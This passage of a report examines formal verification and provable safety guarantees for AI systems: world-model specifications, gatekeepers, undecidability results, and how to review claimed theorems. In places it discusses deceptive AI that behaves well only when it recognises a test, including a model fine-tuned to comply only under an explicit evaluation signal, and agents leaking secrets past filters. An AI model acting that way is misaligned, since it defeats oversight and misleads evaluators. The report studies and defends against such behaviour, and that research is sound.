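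An outright refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. This is because, if NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, as long as zero-avoidance is rare. AI systems have been getting closer to proving results of this kind. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23, 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. Neither proof settles the no-coincidence conjecture, which remains open. A refutation that relied on an unproved cryptographic assumption might come sooner.

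ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit is zero-avoiding by chance. ARC would instead accept a specific verifier that seems to work, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

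## Guarantees for whole systems built on a world model and a specification

A proof about a network's weights only covers its outputs, but whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. A guarantee about harm therefore needs a mathematical model of the world as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that combine three parts:

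- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This is a research programme, not a theorem about any existing advanced agent. Any guarantee it produced would be a conditional theorem, because the world model is an assumption. The claim that the method can cover advanced agents is a conjecture.

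### A water tank

Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank that supplies a few houses.

In the world model, if the tank holds x litres now, it will hold x + u − d litres a minute later, where u is the amount the AI lets in (0 to 10 litres) and d is the amount the houses use (0 to 6 litres). The model gives no probabilities for d. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, with a model that specifies a set of things people might do and a verifier that must cover them all. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses use the same idea.

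The specification is that the level always stays between 20 and 100 litres, because the pump runs dry below 20.

The AI may be a neural network that nobody understands, so the engineers add a simple guard. Above 90 litres, the guard closes the inlet. Below 26, it sets the inflow to at least 6. Otherwise the AI decides. The verifier then checks three cases:

- Above 90 litres, the level can't rise, and it falls to 84 at the lowest.
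- Below 26, the inflow covers the largest possible use, so the level can't fall, and it stays below 36.
- From 26 to 90, the new level is between 20 and 100.

If the level starts in the permitted range, it therefore stays there forever, whatever the AI does.

Suppose the sensor reads 3 litres too low. At a true level of 93 it shows 90, the guard leaves the inlet open, the AI adds 10 litres and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, and the verifier's output doesn't reveal the problem, because the model has no sensor in it. The engineers can only allow for errors they think of. If they thought of this one, they could add a sensor error of up to 3 litres to the model and move the guard's thresholds to 29 and 87. The proof would then cover this error, and the AI would have slightly less freedom.

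A second error is that the model describes the water level only once a minute, so it can miss a failure in between. Suppose the tank holds 20 litres and the guard lets in 6 litres over the next minute, but the houses use 6 litres in the first ten seconds. Only 1 litre has flowed in by then, so the level is 15 and the pump runs dry. By the end of the minute the level is back at 20, so the model shows no failure.

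Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, the guarantee for the tank falls to 59 percent over a year. ε is a judgement, and a small chance of error per step poorly describes a faulty sensor, which is wrong from the first minute.

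The tank is an easy case. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The tank's specification, a handwritten rule for a limited property, is at level 3. Their scale for world models puts black-box simulators at level 1 and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics at level 4. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes world models that agents can both learn and formally analyse as a vision, although it cites progress on parts of that vision.

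### The case for the programme

The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes an especially ambitious version that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. AI systems would have to prove that each action meets a formal specification before carrying it out, and secure hardware would enforce the rule. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, computer chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would all require safety checks, so the attackers would have to defeat every one.

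A major attraction is that, as with Lean, nobody has to trust the system that writes the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a language model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it. Even a superintelligent AI can't find a valid proof of a false statement from true axioms. The checker can have bugs, as Lean's did, but a small checker is much easier to inspect and repair than a large AI model.

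Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing isn't enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Their paper compares AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

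### Objections and replies

Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would need a way to show that a new sequence is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

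Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that a perfect model of physics wouldn't by itself show whether a molecule is toxic, and that an accurate model of human behaviour would be a general AI. They reply that a model can leave uncertain things open, as the tank model does with water use. This works for the tank because water use has a low maximum. But if the model for an AI that gives medical advice allowed for everything patients might do, it would include patients who misuse good advice, so no useful system would pass.

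They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a stronger reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

Even with a good world model, somebody must define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what a network believes.

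Proposals include using proxies that are easier to specify, combining several specifications, or writing logical rules in which a trained network recognises concepts that are hard to define. The guarantee then also depends on the assumption that the network recognises those concepts correctly. A proxy preserves the guarantee only if it is at least as strict as the real requirement, which can rule out useful behaviour. For example, a robot arm that never moves within two metres of a person can't hit anyone, but it also can't hand anyone a cup. One advantage of specifications over many reward functions is that a system can satisfy a specification completely, and then has no reason to keep optimising.

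A third objection is that the proofs are about models instead of the world. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "verified" to mean many different things. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

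A comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, apparently by Omohundro, adds that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. For the tank, they could install an overflow pipe at the 100-litre mark. If the pipe was wide enough and unblocked, the level could not exceed 100 litres, whatever the sensor showed. This is a good reply for equipment engineers can redesign, but they can't redesign patients or ecosystems. The comment also concedes that the transition to provably safe technology may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

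### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024, initially under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs.

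In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning track, which would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. He also says that ARIA was already more likely than not to reject every applicant.

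In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that the £18 million intended for this work went instead to an open-source toolkit. The toolkit lets large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which the proofs can't check.

The programme has shifted its focus from building agreement about gatekeepers to making society more resilient, because Ammann, now its director, considers timely international agreement less likely than before. The toolkit was originally for controlling physical equipment, but its scope now includes software, computer hardware and scientific models. Applications can be purely digital, and the first priority is cybersecurity. Power grids and clinical trials remain possible later uses.

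One reason to start with cybersecurity is that verification has already worked there. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort such proofs need has grown quickly with the size of the system, but ARIA hopes AI will change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

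These changes make the programme more practical but move it away from guaranteeing how a powerful AI behaves. A verified firewall protects people from some AI-assisted attacks whether or not the attacking AI is safe. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the AI agents that will do the verification work will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

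### Machine-written proofs about software

Five months after the revised thesis, Anthropic and the startup Theorem showed how quickly AI was reducing the effort that software proofs require. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from the *fuzz tests* that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had for these libraries. Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Anthropic turned the tests into claims about every input up to a certain size, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

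According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim for each of the 239 entry points is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on all of the more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs contain about 180 million lines.

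Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in the libexpat library. In another part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for its data format.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That proof can't show that the description is accurate. In a separate test, the new interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

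The library proofs cover only the chosen entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The model assumes a single-threaded program with no dynamically linked libraries and a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor that works correctly. Anthropic published specifications for the targets that remained unproved.

Many desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running as a Linux process.

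### Why an agent's conduct is harder to verify

These software proofs avoid most of the objections to the wider programme. The world model describes a processor and an operating system, both designed to follow definite rules. The same basic specification, that the program must not crash or misuse memory, suits almost any software.

Specifications are harder to write when they depend on what a particular program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that accepts the same voucher twice may never crash.

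Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked an AI model to formalise some software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the software is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the formal model becomes the main difficulty.

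For an agent, these choices are most of the problem. Suppose an AI assistant uses a verified email program to send a confidential file to the wrong person. The program works as specified, and every proof about it still holds. To rule out the mistake, a specification would have to define who may see which files, and the verifier would need a model of who uses each address.

Verified code can still restrict what an agent does. For example, a verified filter could block every attachment sent outside the company. If the agent had no other way to send files, this would work even if the agent were trying to leak them. But the filter would also block legitimate attachments, and it wouldn't stop a colleague from passing on a file the agent had sent them.

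## What cannot be guaranteed

No safety checker can read any program an AI writes and always report correctly whether it is safe to run, because some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method. Other guarantees are impossible because the necessary information is missing, even with unlimited computing power. Researchers have proved limits of both kinds, though some of their conclusions go well beyond the proofs.

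### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could do this. We could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "never stops". D would be wrong about G in both cases, so D cannot exist.

For any program M, we can write a longer program that runs M in isolation and then, if M stops, does something forbidden, such as deleting a company's records. The longer program is safe exactly when M never stops. If some method eventually certified every safe program and never certified an unsafe one, anyone could find out whether M stops by running M while applying the method to the longer program. Either M would stop or the method would certify the longer program. Turing proved that no method can determine whether every program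 stops, so no such certification method exists.

Even a short program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test.

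### Rice's theorem and superintelligence

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that does nothing lacks the property and a program Q has it. A program that runs M silently and then behaves like Q has the property exactly when M stops, so no algorithm can detect the property in every program. If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument applies to the property's opposite. The undecidability of corrigibility is another such result. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

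Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their forbidden step is an operation that harms people, and they prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will cause harm. To conclude that a superintelligent machine cannot be contained, they assume that it must be able to run any program. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs.

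The theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim in the title. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers need proofs about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code.

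Every checker gets some program wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is a program that every checker gets wrong. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs for particular programs, such as the water-tank controller and the libraries that Claude verified. Some safe programs do lack a proof of safety in a given theory, but nobody has to build an AI that way. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in a consistent theory and misbehaves if it finds one. The program is safe because there is no contradiction to find, but the theory can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency.

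Containment also doesn't always require predicting what a program will do. In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, harm comes from one labelled operation, so a guard that blocks this operation would prevent the harm whatever program the machine ran. Real harms aren't labelled, and the theorem doesn't address how to specify them so that a guard could recognise them.

Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that any practical check must have a positive error rate, but the errors can all be on the cautious side. A checker that approves only programs with valid proofs of safety never approves an unsafe one, although it rejects some safe ones.

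### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle gives a more detailed account of what checking can achieve. Call a set of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually recognises every program in the set and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the set. Pérez-Acle proves different results for three rules:

- *Never do a forbidden thing.* Violations are confirmable, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule. Compliance isn't confirmable, by the argument about M.
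- *Never reveal a secret.* A program must publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives. Neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and if one run has published a 0 and the other nothing, the second may only be slow.
- *Answer every request eventually.* Neither side is confirmable here either. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next, and one that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

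This pattern follows from a general theorem about rules for visible behaviour. Such a rule is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list finite records of events such that a program satisfies the rule if and only if it produces one of those records. A finite record can show that a program has opened the safe, but not that a program will never open it.

Any rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. No finite record distinguishes this program from one that is about to act, so such records can't always confirm compliance if the rule permits the program, or violation if the rule forbids it. Rule-writers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by requiring an early, visible action. For example, if the rule is "publish a signed statement before changing any file", a finite record can establish compliance permanently.

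Any approval procedure that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the procedure's own length. This program searches for its own approval and does the forbidden thing if it finds that approval. The procedure can't approve it, because approval would make it unsafe, so the program never does the forbidden thing and is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple procedures of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its procedure.

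### Time limits and admissible lists

Real machines are finite, and operators can limit how long a program runs. To find out whether a program breaks a rule within T steps, they can run it in a sandbox for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that, on a computer that can simulate programs efficiently, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If the checker finished early enough, a program could run it on its own code and use the remaining steps to do the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

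In an experiment with eight checkers and time limits of 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right about the program designed to defeat it. A checker that used half the time was wrong at every limit. Removing the time limit on a finite machine doesn't help, because a machine with m bits of memory can go through 2^m states before it repeats one, which is about 10^30 states for 100 bits.

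But a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program. Let O be the set of programs it must admit and P the set of all permitted programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, admit everything in O and admit nothing forbidden exactly when there is a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and an algorithm that always decides whether a program is in A. The proof is immediate, because A is simply the set of programs that the gatekeeper admits.

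The Linux kernel has a gatekeeper of this kind for eBPF programs, which extend the kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The theorem doesn't settle whether a similar set of provably safe programs could include everything people want from an advanced agent, and that question remains open.

### How often the hard cases occur

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

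Up to 0.37 percent of compliant programs kept failing the confidentiality check even when the tests ran longer. Their two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

These results suggest that hard cases are rare among ordinary programs, but they are weak evidence about advanced AI. The figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't classify, which would include the hardest cases. A capable AI trying to get past a checker would also look for the rare exceptions instead of writing programs at random.

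### Building only systems that come with proofs

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI and propose building only AIs that come with proofs. Developers would start with a finite set of components that have a desired property, then combine them using operations that preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems that all have the property.

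An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation. If its input has L bits, developers could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that requires less computation, in which a *judge function* checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. An agent that calls a network in a loop may never stop, so they would add a step counter or another mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

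The main point made by Melo and colleagues is right, and it agrees with the theorem about admissible sets. But a guarantee that a system halts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful safety proof. The water-tank controller can run forever, and its invariant still proves that the level stays within the limits. A system that always halts may have far too many inputs to check, as they acknowledge.

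The filter also leaves the hardest part to the judge function. If the judge approves a harmful output, the system can release it and still satisfy the theorem. The judge can also miss harm that builds up over several outputs, as can a guardrail that checks actions one at a time.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that Melo and colleagues' approach can't work for a general AI. The first argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But this is again a result about arbitrary statements, and it doesn't rule out a proof of one statement about one design, which is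 what a developer needs.

The second argument is about self-modification. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to this property.

A corollary contains two much stronger claims, both of which are false. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe after the next change. The second is that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

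An example in the paper refutes the first claim. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The corollary's proof does not account for the theorem covering programs whose present status is unknown.

A small change to the example refutes the second claim. The rule now checks the program's answer to input 0. If that answer is even, the rule adds 2 to all the program's answers. If it is odd, the successor never answers anything. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. A program that answers 0 to every input is followed by one that answers 2, then one that answers 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet a one-line induction proves that every program in the sequence always answers.

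Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. But a small proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, can verify the work of a much more capable system. Löb's theorem limits what a self-modifying agent can prove about its successors, but it doesn't imply that only unchanging systems can be safe.

### Goals that behaviour cannot reveal

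Other limits would remain even if computation were unlimited. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI that can already predict everything a person will do and is trying to infer what that person values. The paper models the person as a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour, including mistakes.

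Someone who always orders tea instead of coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible. In general, a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike in every situation, so watching them for longer won't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

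An AI that does not know what a person values can choose badly for them. Suppose it must press one of two buttons for the person, and each has a value between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret, meaning the value lost by pressing the worse button, is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

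Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols to the description. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as "this person values doing exactly what they do". Armstrong and Mindermann call these results "semi-formal" because the length of a description depends on the programming language, so this report classes them as sketched.

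An AI that learns people's values from their behaviour needs an assumption about how they fall short of rationality, and it can't get that assumption from observation alone. The off-switch theorem makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the human is rational.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

Behavioural tests of AI systems face a similar problem. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which developers test an agent on 1,000 maps where every bridge over lava has guardrails. An agent that always avoids the lava passes every test, but so does one that avoids it only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut.

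Santos-Grueiro proved that if two policies agree on everything the tests cover and differ elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can distinguish them. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. The agent doesn't have to recognise the test, since the policies could differ on an input that nobody tried. To show that trained models can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

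A second result is more informative. Let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any set of actions. Let I be the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the agent's inputs carry about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely, then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the agent's only clue is right 55 percent of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 95 percent of the time, the limit on V is 99 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Making tests resemble real use therefore has a provable benefit, but even a limit of 10 points would be far too loose for a catastrophic action.

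### Agreeing on many goals

People must also tell AI systems what they want, and they may disagree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much N participants, human or AI, must communicate to agree on M goals. They agree on a goal if, with high probability, their estimates of its value are within ε of one another. Nayebi's general lower bound states that, in the worst case, they must exchange at least a constant times

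M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have.

This bound is too small to support Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". With 1,000 goals, 1,000 participants, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, it comes to about 7 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The number of goals or participants would have to be enormous to make the task impossible.

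The factor N² is also doubtful. In a longer version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) derives the bound from goals whose value is a sum of private numbers. Two people who each know one of the numbers need to exchange roughly log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 7 when ε is 0.01. But N people can pass a running total along a line and then send the result back, which takes about 2N messages, so the total number of bits grows only slightly faster than N.

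A stronger bound also depends on D, the number of situations each goal covers. If the situations are the 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 tokens long, no feasible amount of communication would be enough. This bound applies only to participants who first reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way, using messages in which each bit has a limited effect on the odds. Participants who can describe their goals with a few general rules may be able to avoid it.

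## How to judge a claimed theorem

Most of the weak guarantees in this field have correct proofs. They are usually weak because they rely on an assumption that no real system meets, or because their conclusion also holds for useless systems. A reviewer can therefore learn a lot from the assumptions and conclusion before checking the proof.

### Eight steps

Suppose a company announces a filter that "provably stops AI agents from leaking secrets". Three detectors read every message an agent sends, and the filter blocks the message if any of them raises an alarm. According to the abstract of the company's paper, if each detector misses 1 percent of leaks, the filter misses only one in a million. A reviewer could test this claim in the following steps, easiest first.

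1. Restate the claim with every quantifier, meaning every "for all", "for some" and "on average". Written out, the theorem is that a leak drawn at random gets past all three detectors with probability at most one in a million. It sets no limit for a leak that an attacker has chosen carefully, which the abstract's wording obscures.

2. List the assumptions and mark each as proved, testable or merely hoped for. The company can prove that every message goes through the filter, and it can test each detector's miss rate. It can only hope that future leaks will resemble the test leaks and that the detectors' errors are independent. The theorem needs all four, so the last two deserve most of the reviewer's time.

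3. Ask whether a useless or harmful system also satisfies the conclusion. A filter that blocks every message never misses a leak. An agent that copies secrets to a public folder doesn't send any messages, so the filter never fails there either. The same question deflates AIXI's Pareto optimality, which every policy shares.

4. Try the smallest example. With two detectors, the claimed miss rate is one in 10,000. But if the second detector is a copy of the first, both miss the same leaks, and the pair still misses 1 percent.

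5. Find the step where an assumption does the work. Here it is the multiplication 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Without independence, the proof gives a limit of 1 percent, no better than a single detector. In the theorem about the Scientist AI predictor, nearly all the work is done by the assumed limit on how much training can favour dangerous predictors.

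6. Put in numbers. If one leak in 1,000 uses a code that none of the detectors can read, the filter misses at least one in 1,000. That is a thousand times the claimed rate, yet each detector can still pass its own 1 percent test. Even at the claimed rate, a million independent leaks have a 63 percent chance of including one that gets through.

7. Ask whether anybody can build a system that meets the hypotheses. Detectors that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. To confirm the combined rate directly, with 95 percent confidence, the company would have to run about three million test leaks without a miss. Sometimes the answer is no for all but extremely short-sighted agents, as with Nayebi's theorem about many rounds.

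8. Compare the theorem with the abstract and the press release. The company's theorem limits the chance that a random leak gets through, if the errors are independent. The announcement leaves out the randomness, the condition and the remaining risk. Sometimes there is nothing to compare yet. The Next Web reported that OpenAI described its result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, on a press call before it had published the proof.

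### Reading a proof sketch

Every proof sketch has gaps, and the reader has to decide which ones matter. Suppose the sketch for the filter reads, "The detectors examine different features, so their errors are independent. The bound follows by a standard calculation." The missing calculation is routine, since it only multiplies three numbers. The serious gap is that the sketch doesn't establish independence, because detectors that examine different features can still fail on the same messages.

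A gap is usually routine if it is a calculation, an application of a textbook theorem whose conditions the author has checked, or a case that really does work like one already shown. The reader can test this by filling the gap for the smallest example. A gap deserves suspicion if the missing step

- asserts that an object with several useful properties exists, without constructing it,
- replaces an idealised system with a real one,
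- would prove most of the theorem by itself, or
- goes from "each case has a limit" to "one limit covers every case".

The last kind is easy to overlook. Suppose a panel has infinitely many buttons, one of which gives a reward, and an agent presses them in order. The agent eventually finds the right button, wherever it is, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. If the limit is 1,000 steps, the agent fails when the reward is at button 1,001, and any larger limit fails in the same way. Someone sketching a proof might miss this difference and conclude that a fixed limit is enough.

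A reader looking for gaps in a proof can start with words such as "clearly" and "similarly". If the author says that a second case is similar, the reader should check that every assumption used in the first case still holds in the second.

### What peer review asks for

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate category for papers whose main contribution is theoretical analysis and proofs. The conference uses a checklist to ask authors whether they have stated all assumptions for every theoretical result and included complete proofs. Authors may put the proofs in supplementary material, but the conference encourages them to then add a short proof sketch to give intuition.

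These are sensible requirements, and the first makes the second step of the procedure much easier. But authors can truthfully answer "yes" to both questions even if no real system meets their assumptions. The checklist item doesn't cover whether a useless system would satisfy the theorem, or whether the abstract goes beyond what the proof supports. Reviewers may check these things anyway, but a completed checklist doesn't show that they did.

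Expert readers also miss errors. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. The company initially thought the solution to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. The original proof about prover-estimator debate was also wrong, although it was written out in full.

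AI can now produce proofs far faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, which is a good argument for machine checking, though it doesn't show that every manuscript with Lean code is correct.

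### Four questions about a Lean proof

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to interpret Lean code. It recommends asking four questions, especially when an AI wrote the code.

**Does the formal statement match the written one?** Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. In the post's example, somebody formalises Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

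Anyone trying to prove the theorem would soon notice this mistake, because the false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its conditions contradict each other, for instance, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, with the relevant definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

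About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

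**Does the code compile?** Jason Rute noted on the Lean Zulip forum (2025) that proofs by cranks and AI models often don't compile. Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena Project's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The code compiled after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author had run it in a sandbox because unfamiliar code can delete files.

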